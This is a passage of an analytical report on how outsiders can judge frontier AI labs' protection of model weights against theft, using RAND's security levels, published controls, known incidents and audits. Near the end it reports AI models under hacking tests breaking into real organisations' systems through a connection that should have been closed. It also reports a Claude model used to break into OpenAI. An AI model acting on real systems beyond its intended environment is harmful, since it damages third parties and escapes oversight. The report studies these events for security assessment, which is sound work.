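| AI Lab Watch, August 2025 | Anthropic | No level; doubts over insiders | Wording of Anthropic's standard | "Dubious" |
| Acharya and Delaney, August 2025 | All | None | | "Impossible to say exactly" |

### Differences between the labs

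Ladish and Thiergart both spoke of "most" labs without listing them. If they meant OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, three companies would make up "most", and the estimate could be right even if the other two had little more than basic security. Thiergart did say that some labs were far behind. None of these analysts gave a security level for Meta. Thiergart's talk covered only labs that keep their weights closed, which leaves out companies that publish them, such as DeepSeek.

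The analysts also disagreed about which lab was ahead. Dean thought Google might be a level above OpenAI and Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner also suspected that Google's infrastructure gave DeepMind the best security of any lab. Stein-Perlman's figure for OpenAI was slightly higher than the one for DeepMind, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks because the two figures can't be ranked against each other. The OpenAI figure was a guess at the lab's real position. For DeepMind, Stein-Perlman accepted the company's statement that it had met SL2, the level its framework recommended, without ruling out that its security was better than that.

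Both analysts' doubts about Anthropic concerned insiders. Dean put the company at SL2 because too many employees could reach the weights, and four months later Stein-Perlman questioned its standard because it left many insiders out. Anthropic may well have been better protected against outside hackers than SL2 requires. A single level doesn't show that difference, because a lab that stops crime groups but not its own staff meets only part of SL3.

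Companies differ less towards the top of the scale. In its July 2025 scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025) graded seven companies on their preparation for extreme security, a measure of future planning rather than current protection. DeepMind scored 5 per cent, Anthropic 3 per cent, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek zero.

The spread at the lower levels matters because a criminal group or state that wants a powerful model can attack a weaker lab instead of the best-defended one, if the weaker lab's model is nearly as good. Ladish expected this problem to persist even if a government ordered every company to reach SL5, because some would still be weaker than others, and saw it as a reason to concentrate the most advanced work in fewer places.

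## What evidence can an outsider have about a lab's security?

The analysts who placed labs at SL2 or SL3 in 2024 and 2025 relied on what labs publish, press coverage of incidents, and contact with people at the labs. An audit with access to internal systems would be stronger evidence, but none of the analysts reported having one.

Outsiders can also learn a little from lab leaders' remarks, safety-index grades and former employees. A leader's remark that a state could steal the company's models is believable because it is unflattering, but such remarks seldom identify which controls are weak. Safety-index grades rely mostly on public documents. Former employees such as Ladish and Aschenbrenner have firsthand knowledge of a lab, but only up to the time they left.

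### What a lab publishes about itself

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, has a short appendix on the security of model weights. It lists ten "notable" controls for models under ASL-3, the stronger of the two sets of safeguards the company uses. Anthropic believes most attackers would find it difficult to steal these weights. It leaves three groups out of that claim:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
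- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which could build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", who have or can request access to systems that process the weights

An outsider can learn more from the attackers a lab excludes from its security claims than from the controls it lists. Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and state attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". A company has little reason to invent a weakness, so an outsider can take this more or less at face value. SL3 includes such insiders, so the admission is direct evidence that Anthropic had not reached SL3 as an outcome in February 2026. Anthropic's claim that it can stop criminal groups deserves more caution, because the company benefits if people believe it and outsiders cannot test it.

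The controls also don't cover every model. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, its most capable models at the time, but not to the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Any published description is selective. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic mentioned more than 100 new controls but described only some of them. The February 2026 appendix withholds part of its entry on two-person approval for public safety reasons. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) says it redacts some details to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. These reasons are sensible, but an outsider cannot tell whether the missing details would reveal strong security or a weakness.

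Anthropic has also made its security standard harder to check. Earlier versions of its safety policy listed required controls, so an outsider could at least ask about each one. By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped the lists, calling them "overly rigid", and kept the general aim of being highly protected against most attackers.

A company can be wrong about its own safeguards, too. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse began in May 2025 and was still going on when the February report came out.

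A lab's plans are useful evidence because they show what it has not finished. Anthropic's roadmap lists security improvements across many areas, and the company wants to complete a "strong majority" of them by July 2027. It also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, describes the more ambitious projects that the company was considering in February. They included a pilot in which staff would use models only through restricted interfaces, without access to the raw weights, and a pilot of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs.

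A lab that plans to pilot a security measure doesn't yet use it everywhere, but it may already have some version of it. Plans also go out of date quickly. In the roadmap's May version, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test work under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

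### Ten SL3 measures at Anthropic

The table compares ten measures from RAND's SL3 benchmark with what Anthropic had published by February 2026. The May 2025 report fills some gaps. "Met" means that Anthropic's description matches the requirement, but it doesn't confirm that the control works.

| SL3 measure | Anthropic's published account | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Track all software on company devices and block known problem programs | Only approved programs can run on employee devices | Met |
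| Automated detection of unusual activity | Central logs with automated detection | Met |
| A few central copies of the weights, which staff cannot duplicate | Technical rules keep weights inside the security perimeter; no account of copies within it | Partly met |
| A cap on data leaving the systems that hold weights (one of three SL3 options) | Limits on transfer rates; no figure | Partly met |
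| Approval by several people for sensitive actions, with no way round it | A second employee must approve access to weights; exceptions remained in 2025 | Partly met |
| Attacks by an elite outside team that has employee credentials | Outside experts simulate attacks; no mention of credentials | Partly met |
| Every way of using the weights hinders copying | Restricted interfaces for all work were only a possible pilot | Unknown |
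| At most 100, 50 and 20 people with the three riskiest kinds of access | No figures | Unknown |
| Background checks for all staff; rescreening every six months for those with access | Continuous vetting was only a possible pilot | Unknown |
| Two independent security layers | Several kinds of control; no account of separate tests | Unknown |

Anthropic's control over software goes further than SL3 requires. It uses an allowlist, which blocks every program not on the list, and RAND does not require one until SL4. SL4 also requires a thorough security review of each program, unless the business has an important need for that program, and Anthropic has not described how it reviews programs. In 2025 it expected the allowlist, together with other protective software, to block "less sophisticated malware", which is a modest aim for a defence against states.

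The limits on outgoing data also resemble SL4, but their value depends on the rate they allow, which Anthropic has not published. Anthropic describes its models as taking up several terabytes. A limit of 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection, would let a thief send out a two-terabyte model in under two days. Under RAND's SL3 example, a cap of 1 per cent of the weights a year, the same theft would take a century. A lab with either limit could truthfully say that it restricts outgoing data.

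There are hints that Anthropic's limit was still loose. In May 2025 the company called its controls "preliminary" and expected that "over time" they would make it very difficult to remove a model before anyone noticed. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic no longer used the word "preliminary", but it claimed only that the limits make large thefts slower and easier to detect. SL4 would also require hardware to enforce the limit on every connection. Anthropic describes network-level restrictions, which may or may not be enforced by hardware.

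Two-person approval shows that having a control doesn't guarantee that it works. An Anthropic employee who wants access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. But RAND also wants at least two people to approve every change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule. In May 2025 Anthropic required extra reviews for "some" changes and was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" across its controls.

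The second person also has to review each request carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks users to approve certain commands before it runs them. Anthropic found that users become careless because nearly all the commands are harmless, and their review appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer and more serious, but Anthropic has not published how often the second person refuses one.

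Some measures are marked unknown rather than unmet because the evidence suggests a gap but doesn't establish one. If Anthropic was only considering restricted interfaces for all work, some staff must have been using the raw weights. However, SL3 allows that on a server with a strict cap on output or on a computer cut off from all networks. Similarly, a lab without continuous vetting might already rescreen people every six months.

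The marks also depend on how strictly the reader interprets RAND's criteria. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic counted 5.2 per cent of its employees as working in "security and security-adjacent roles", just above RAND's 5 per cent. If one in twenty of those people did work that RAND would not count, the share would fall below 5 per cent.

### What the known incidents show

Analysts who doubt the labs' security often cite incidents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to public accounts, nobody reached a closed model's weights in any of the five cases below.

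In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI has not publicly explained how the hacker got in. It told its staff and board in 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data had been taken. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024.

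Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year from May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Ding had legitimate access, so the failure was in Google's monitoring of outgoing data, which missed the PDFs that Aschenbrenner described. That method would not work for weights, but an insider still went unnoticed for months at the company that Dean and Aschenbrenner thought probably had the best security.

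Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. Insider-threat programmes try to get staff to report such things. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

Anthropic had three lapses in the spring of 2026:

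- **Content system, March.** Fortune found that almost 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the Claude Mythos model, were open to anyone on the internet. The system made uploads public unless someone changed the setting, and nobody had. It held material for the company's website, not weights.
- **Claude Code, end of March.** Anthropic released a version of the tool with a debugging file that let readers reconstruct about half a million lines of its source code. The checks on what goes into a release failed. Claude Code sends requests to a model over the internet, so the package contained no weights.
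- **Mythos Preview, April.** Bloomberg reported that a small group had used this model without permission, although Anthropic had restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. They went through the systems of an outside vendor, where access control failed. They could send requests to the model, but there is no sign that they could copy it. Anthropic said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

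The first two lapses are poor evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights. They suggest that it was careless with settings and releases while it was growing quickly. RAND expects a lab at SL2 to monitor its critical security settings, but a system for publishing web pages is hardly critical to protecting the weights.

The Mythos case is more relevant, because the group got in through a supplier even though Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its partners had to have equivalent controls. SL3 also requires any supplier whose staff or services could reach sensitive material to match the lab's own security. Using a model through someone else's account is still much easier than stealing it, because a lab has to let customers send requests but never has to let them read the weights.

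### Does the lack of a known theft show that security is adequate?

RAND's count of leaked models is based on press reports about Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, and a model from the French lab Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Neither leak involved a break-in at the lab. Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The claim that nobody has stolen a leading lab's weights can therefore mean only that no public report describes an attacker copying a top model that its developer was keeping to itself.

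Good security would explain that record, but so would a lack of serious attempts. A thief might also have succeeded without the lab noticing, or the lab might have noticed and kept quiet. OpenAI kept quiet for more than a year about the 2023 intrusion, which it thought was the work of a hacker acting alone.

There is reason to distrust the public record of attacks by states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. It concludes that estimates based only on detected operations would systematically understate how feasible and common advanced attacks are. Outsiders cannot check what the experts said, and the experts were speaking about targets in general. But AI labs are unlikely to be an exception,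 because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it quietly.

To see how much this matters, suppose a lab's security is either weak, with a 50 per cent chance that a state has already stolen its weights, or strong, with a 5 per cent chance, and that an outsider initially considers the two equally likely.

| Share of state thefts that become public | Chance of no known theft if security is weak | Chance of no known theft if security is strong | Outsider's resulting belief in strong security |
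|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| One in ten | 95% | 99.5% | 51% |

The numbers are invented, but whenever nearly all thefts stay secret, a clean record should barely change what an outsider believes about a lab's protection against states.

The public record is better evidence about theft by criminals. A gang that stole a famous model would probably try to sell it, publish it or extort the lab, any of which would make discovery more likely. The lack of any known case is some evidence that the labs can stop ordinary hackers, which is roughly SL2. It is weaker evidence for SL3, because outsiders don't know how many capable gangs have seriously tried, and an insider might pass a copy to a single buyer who says nothing.

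### What staff can and cannot tell an outsider

Staff can fill in some of what a lab leaves out of its public documents. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to every full-time employee, so thousands of people may know which improvements the company thinks it still needs. Researchers know from their daily work whether they can access the raw weights. Thiergart remarked that weights were sometimes still on laptops in 2025, which no lab would advertise.

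But a well-run security team keeps some information from its own colleagues. At SL3, RAND recommends setting up decoys called honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when opened, without letting most employees know which ones are in use. At SL4, it adds monitoring systems that most staff cannot see. An ordinary researcher may therefore underestimate a lab's defences. They would also be unlikely to hear about a break-in that the security team had missed or was still investigating.

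Security specialists know more, but they disagree about what counts as secure. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be safe if more than a few dozen people can access them. Others thought restricting access that far was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They argued just as heatedly about whether caps on output work. RAND also found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain attack tools or assumed the tools were infeasible. Two honest employees could place the same lab at different security levels, so their answers are more useful on factual questions, such as how many people can copy the weights.

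Readers also have difficulty judging secondhand testimony. Lab staff usually speak in confidence, so an analyst who relies on them can seldom say who they were or what they had seen. When several analysts arrive at the same figure, they may have talked to the same few people.

### What an audit would add

Labs already undergo some audits. By May 2025 Anthropic had several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an accountant tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. These certifications are good evidence of orderly security, but neither requires an auditor to check RAND's list or to attack the weights as a crime syndicate would. Outside auditors also reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and made what the company called "important suggestions",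 which it did not publish.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a fuller kind of audit, in which independent experts would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify labs' safety and security claims, including those about model theft. They argue that publishing more cannot replace such audits, since many of the relevant details should stay secret and take expertise to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in its adoption, but their argument fits the gaps in Anthropic's published account well.

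Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The authors consider it the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more internal information, depends less on the company's word and looks at the company as a whole. The authors want the most advanced labs to reach it soon.
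- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, checks would be continuous, and the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

These levels measure the audit, not the lab's security. An AAL-2 audit could find that a lab is only at SL1, and a lab at SL3 might never have been audited.

The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters for the four measures marked unknown at Anthropic. In an AAL-1 audit, the company might supply the number of people who can copy the weights, and the auditor might check that it fits the written policy. An AAL-2 auditor would be better placed to take the list of permissions from the system itself and look for accounts that the company had forgotten. The AAL-2 auditor could also sample staff vetting records to see whether rescreening happened on time, and could test the independent layers by repeating the separate attacks that RAND's benchmark calls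 for.

Looking at the whole company also guards against what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is judging the whole from one part. An auditor who examined only the servers that answer customers' requests could miss a poorly guarded copy of the weights in a research cluster.

Outside reviewers with extra access have already disagreed with a lab. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material from Anthropic to review the company's case that its models posed very little risk from automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was more favourable about Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by AI models, which it read without redactions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic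 had generally presented the evidence clearly.

Neither review was about the security of weights, but Anthropic's rules now make such a review easier to arrange. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023; updated April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of any risk report and must approve the reviewer.

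Even a good audit of weight security would have limits. Brundage and colleagues stress that auditors need a meaningful standard to audit against, and RAND says its benchmarks are not such a standard. An auditor could still report which SL3 measures a lab has in place, but would have to judge separately whether the lab would stop an OC3 attack. That depends partly on attack methods the auditor has never seen. RAND assumes that states have some attacks that security experts do not know about.

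Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. A finding about background checks might stay valid for months, but the next software update could invalidate one about network settings.

Finally, most outsiders would never see the full audit. Brundage and colleagues expect it to go to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. Readers of the summary would still have to trust the auditor, who would have seen the systems and, if the safeguards on independence worked, would have no stake in the result.

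## How is mixed evidence turned into a single level, and how sure can it be?

An auditor who had checked all of RAND's measures at a lab would still have to turn the results into a single level, and labs don't always adopt the measures in order. RAND generally advises labs to put mature versions of one level's measures in place before spending heavily on the next level. But it says a lab with only a few years to move up several levels may need to start early on the slowest measures from the higher levels. A sensibly run lab can therefore have some SL4 measures while it still lacks some from SL3.

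### Three rules for assigning a level

An analyst could use any of these rules:

- **Full benchmark.** The lab is at the highest level whose list of measures it meets completely, along with all the lists below it.
- **Closest match.** The lab is at the level whose list its own measures most resemble.
- **Attacker.** The lab is at the level that corresponds to the most capable attacker it would probably stop.

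Suppose a hypothetical lab has every measure from SL1 and SL2, 34 of the roughly 40 in RAND's overview of SL3, and eight of the roughly 40 in its overview of SL4. One of the eight is hardware that limits how much data can leave the servers that answer customers' requests. The missing SL3 measures include an insider-threat programme and strict limits on access, so 200 researchers can copy the weights to a research cluster.

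| Rule | What decides the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | Six SL3 measures are missing | SL2 |
| Closest match | The lab has 85 per cent of the SL3 measures but only 20 per cent of the SL4 ones | SL3 |
| Attacker, considering only a state's attack on the customer-facing servers | The hardware limit would probably stop it | "Partly SL4" |
| Attacker, considering everyone in OC3 | Any of the 200 researchers could copy the weights | SL2 |

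Four analysts could agree on every fact about this lab and still publish three different levels.

The full-benchmark rule is the easiest to apply consistently, but it can be unreasonably strict. For example, RAND's SL2 list includes careful disposal of printed material, so a lab that neglected only this would drop to SL1, even though stealing several terabytes of weights on paper would be impractical. RAND seems to allow some leeway, since it wrote that its work lets organisations assess whether they "roughly meet the threshold" of a level.

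The closest-match rule has the opposite fault, because it treats the measures as interchangeable. The six that the invented lab lacks could be trivial or the most important. An analyst could try to fix this by giving some measures more weight, but RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which mattered most.

The attacker rule is closest to RAND's definition of the levels and to what most readers want to know. It is also the hardest to check, and analysts can easily misuse it by picking a convenient attack. Nevo and colleagues define each class of attacker as able to do everything the classes below it can. A state can bribe a researcher just as a crime syndicate can, so a lab that cannot stop its own staff from copying the weights has not reached SL4 in RAND's sense, however good its hardware is.

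Of the analysts who assigned security levels to labs in 2024 and 2025, only Dean spelled out a rule for doing so, a version of the attacker rule with a 95 per cent threshold. Ladish also described the labs mainly by the attackers they could stop. Thiergart spoke of labs "finishing" one level and "getting solidly" to the next, which sounds more like progress through a list of measures. Ladish and Thiergart gave similar ranges, but they may not have been measuring the same thing.

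### How the risks from different routes add up

Strong defences on one route to the weights do not make up for a gap on another. RAND says that in most cases, being vulnerable to a single attack vector is enough to compromise an organisation.

To illustrate the strength of this effect with invented numbers, suppose an attacker can try three independent routes to the weights: hacking the network (a 5 per cent chance of success), going through a supplier (5 per cent) and recruiting an employee (40 per cent). The attacker fails only if all three routes fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 46 per cent.

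| Change to the lab's security | Hacking | Supplier | Employee | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 40% | 46% |
| Strengthen the two strong routes | 1% | 1% | 40% | 41% |
| Halve the risk on the weak route | 5% | 5% | 20% | 28% |
| Bring the weak route level with the others | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% |

Making the two strong routes five times safer lowers the total by only about five percentage points. That work might still add a dozen measures to the lab's tally and raise its level under the closest-match rule. Assuming independence makes little difference here, because the weak route accounts for most of the total, which must lie between 40 and 50 per cent however the three outcomes are related.

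Independence matters much more for security layers, because an attacker has to defeat all of them. If a recruited employee must get past two independent layers and has a 40 per cent chance of beating each, the chance of beating both is 16 per cent, and the lab's total risk falls from 46 to about 24 per cent. If the same stolen administrator's account opens both layers, the second layer adds nothing and the total stays at 46 per cent. An outsider who reads that a lab has "multiple layers" cannot tell which case applies.

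The risk of theft also depends on the number of attempts. Under RAND's definitions, a system can "likely thwart" certain operations, but the definitions don't specify how many it should survive or over what period. A lab with a 10 per cent risk of losing its weights in each attempt would likely thwart any one of them, but its risk over ten independent attempts would be about 65 per cent. To keep the overall risk below 10 per cent, it would have to hold the risk from each attempt to about 1 per cent. If all ten attackers depend on the same flaw, though, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the overall risk may be close to that of a single attempt.

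None of the analysts say how many attempts they had in mind when they placed a lab at a level. Two analysts could agree on a lab's chance of stopping one crime syndicate but assign the lab different levels because one expected a single attempt and the other expected ten.

### Disagreements among RAND's experts

The boundaries between the levels are also uncertain. RAND's experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but differed over the details of SL3. Some thought SL3 should be slightly stricter, others slightly less strict, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

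The experts disagreed about what is possible at all at SL4 and SL5. The most optimistic view was that the SL3 benchmark is enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states. The most pessimistic was that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. RAND does not say how many experts held either view. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm labs' productivity, collaboration and culture.

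Disagreement among RAND's experts affects some placements more than others. Most of them would probably have agreed on what it means for a lab to be at SL2. But their differences over where SL3 begins are about as large as the gap between "at SL3" and "just below SL3", so a lab could pass one expert's version of the benchmark and fail another's. An expert who thought SL3 measures could stop anyone would also find an SL3 rating much more reassuring than RAND does.

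The experts agreed most about conventional hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. Their opinions on physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence varied widely. This makes it harder to place Anthropic and OpenAI, since many of the analysts' doubts concern insiders. RAND did find growing agreement that insiders are a serious risk, but experts can agree on this and still disagree about how often a bribe or an extortion attempt would work.

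Small differences of opinion can move a defence from one level to another, because RAND sorts defences by whether an attack has more than a 20 per cent chance of success. Opinions differed especially widely on side-channel attacks, which did not pass that threshold for OC3. If the experts' middle estimate had been 22 per cent instead of, say, 18, RAND would have put defences against these attacks on the SL3 list. A lab without those defences would then have missed SL3, even though its security was the same.

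The experts' main point of agreement about attacks specific to AI software was that nobody knew much about them. They were also unsure how well many of the proposed defences work. The SL2 list still includes some of these defences, such as adding a secret prefix to users' prompts, and a strict analyst would mark a lab down for lacking them.

### How confident are the analysts?

No analyst gave a probability for a lab's placement in 2024 or 2025. Dean's 95 per cent is the chance a lab must have of defeating an attack to qualify for a level. Dean did not say how likely OpenAI or Anthropic was to be at level 2. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which retells the Financial Times story, reports that the 2026 assessments put the two companies at or just below SL3, but it gives no probability either.

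Most analysts instead hedged with phrases such as "informed guess" and "my estimation". These phrases are honest, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the analyst was 55 or 90 per cent sure.

A range such as "SL2 to SL3" could mean that the analyst doesn't know which of the two levels a lab has reached, that some labs are at SL2 and others at SL3, or that a typical lab has finished the SL2 list and part of the SL3 list. Only the first of these expresses the analyst's uncertainty, so the ranges aren't error bars. Ladish and Thiergart both seem to have meant some mixture.

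A probability for each level would be more informative than a range. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a lab is below SL2, a 55 per cent chance that it is at SL2, a 30 per cent chance that it is at SL3 and a 5 per cent chance that it is higher. The analyst could fairly summarise this as "SL2 to SL3", but a reader would not learn that the analyst considered SL2 nearly twice as likely as SL3, or that there was a one in ten chance that the lab was below SL2.

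Even an analyst who gave such numbers would have had little chance to check their accuracy. Labs don't publish audited security levels to compare estimates with, so none of these analysts has a track record. A theft would be some evidence of a lab's level, but a lab at SL3 could lose its weights through bad luck while one at SL1 is never attacked.

### How independent are the estimates?

The placements look more convincing together than individually because several people reached about the same answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they could all have made the same mistake.

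Nearly all the analysts used RAND's scale. A common scale makes estimates easier to compare, but if RAND drew a boundary in the wrong place, everyone who uses the scale repeats the error. Aschenbrenner did not use it in 2024 and reached a much bleaker view than the others, but his evidence was weak.

The same people also turn up repeatedly, which shows how small the field is. Ladish had talked with Nevo and Lahav before giving an estimate. RAND's 2024 report thanks Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, among other experts, and the Financial Times quoted her in its story on the 2026 assessments. This overlap is less damaging than it may sound, because RAND notes that the people it thanks don't all support its conclusions. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also reproduces Neuberger's remark that the labs "could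 do a lot more" and should have to, which is an opinion about effort and does not name a level.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this kind of overlap reduces the value of combining estimates. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With five estimates and a correlation of 0.6, that is about one and a half independent estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation between these analysts, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Still, five similar placements may well be only slightly better evidence than two.

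### What interests do the estimators and the labs have?

Many of the people who rate the labs also want them to spend more on security. Nevo has called for a national sprint to reach SL5. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, whose mission, according to its *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is to let US labs switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Low ratings strengthen the case for both projects, but the raters may also be campaigning for better security because they sincerely concluded that it is poor.

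The same people depend on the labs' goodwill, which could push their estimates up. The task force's roughly 50 participants include decision-makers and security engineers from the labs. Lahav's firm, Irregular, tests the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. Such a firm benefits when labs take security seriously but has little to gain from embarrassing a client. Lahav has not publicly placed Anthropic at a level, so this is mainly a reason for caution about future ratings. RAND says that gifts from its supporters paid for the 2024 report, but does not name them.

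The labs have a simpler interest in high ratings. Customers and governments want to know that dangerous models are safe from theft, and a lab's own safety policy may require a certain level of security before the lab can use or release a model. Higher security is also expensive. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. Mehta reports that these steps could slow the development of models, and a lab that already counts as secure enough can put them off.

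None of this shows that any estimate is wrong. But an analyst's interests matter more when the estimate comes without evidence, because readers who cannot check the reasoning have to rely on the analyst's judgment and honesty.

### Do outsiders rate the labs too low?

Labs keep many of their controls secret, and an outsider may assume that a lab lacks a measure it has not mentioned. The full-benchmark rule makes this worse, because one missing measure is enough to show that a lab does not meet the SL3 benchmark. To show that a lab does meet it, an analyst would have to confirm about 40 measures at SL3 and all those at the two levels below, which an outsider with incomplete information can hardly ever do. Even if every lab had quietly met the SL3 benchmark in 2025, careful outsiders might still have written "SL2, perhaps more".

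Outsiders are also unlikely to know about measures that a lab uses in place of those on RAND's list, let alone how well they work. Faisal reports that Anthropic made a related complaint about the 2026 assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

### Or too high?

Secrecy hides weaknesses as well as strengths, and a control that exists on paper may not be working. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) describes an example that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During tests of their hacking skills, three of the company's models got into or interacted with the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic found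 the incidents only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test records, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The tests had nothing to do with storing weights, but an outsider who had read that they took place offline and given Anthropic credit for it would have been wrong.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, although the models exploited ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords. Analysts who infer that a lab is secure because it has reported no theft assume that it would have noticed one.

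It is also unsafe to assume that a rich and famous lab can keep small teams out. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) described how three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model. They were a much smaller team than the ten professionals in RAND's description of an OC3 operation. The break-in alone does not put OpenAI below SL3, because the company's weights should have further defences around them.

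RAND gives reasons to expect analysts to overestimate protection against state attackers. Organisations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have suffered severe breaches. Analysts also often judge a system by the cost of attacking it, such as $500,000 for a way to take over the Chrome browser. A state that has already built or bought such a tool can reuse it for much less, so the full price overstates how well the system is protected.

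Outsiders who count a lab's measures against RAND's list tend to rate it too low, because every undisclosed control looks like a gap. They are more likely to rate it too high when they judge whether it would actually stop an attack, because an overlooked route can change the risk more than undisclosed defences do. In the invented example with three routes, learning of excellent secret defences on the two strong routes would lower the estimated risk only from 46 to 41 per cent. Finding a fourth route with a 40 per cent chance of success, such as a forgotten copy of the weights, would raise it to about 68 per cent.

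## What did the assessments of 2026 find?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a summary included in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, said it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately answered its questions.

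"At or just below" could mean that one company is at SL3 and the other slightly short of it, or that both are so close to SL3 that the reviewers could not tell whether they had reached it.

Whether a lab is rated at SL3 or just below it matters, even though the gap is small. Faisal explains the rating as enough to stop cybercriminals but not state hackers, and Mehta likewise writes that the existing safeguards may work against criminals. That is true of a lab at SL3, but the safeguards of a lab just below it would fall short against criminals as well as against China.

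The rating also became vaguer as outlets repeated it. Reuters, Faisal and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) all give it as "at or just below", presumably close to the original wording. Mehta writes "at or below", which would also cover a lab at SL1, and the short description attached to Mehta's article puts both companies below level 3. EconoTimes points out that the level describes the companies, while the warning about state hackers describes their AI systems. RAND meant its levels for individual systems.

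### Who reviewed the companies, and how?

The only account of who did the reviews comes from Anthropic, through one journalist, Faisal. Faisal reports that the company disputed the characterisation of the assessments and said RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. Reuters and EconoTimes mention RAND only as the creator of the scale. Anthropic had no obvious reason to name the wrong organisation, but no other source confirms RAND's role.

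In *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), the Israeli news site ynet describes the assessments as new and as carried out "at" the two companies. That wording suggests inspectors were on site, which would contradict Anthropic's account. But it may equally be loose phrasing in a retelling of another newspaper's story, and it is not enough reason to doubt Anthropic's account.

Reuters, Faisal and EconoTimes do not say when the reviews took place, what the reviewers examined or whether anyone will publish the results. The date alone could affect how to interpret the rating, because Anthropic's defences changed during 2026 and a spring review would describe older defences than a November review.

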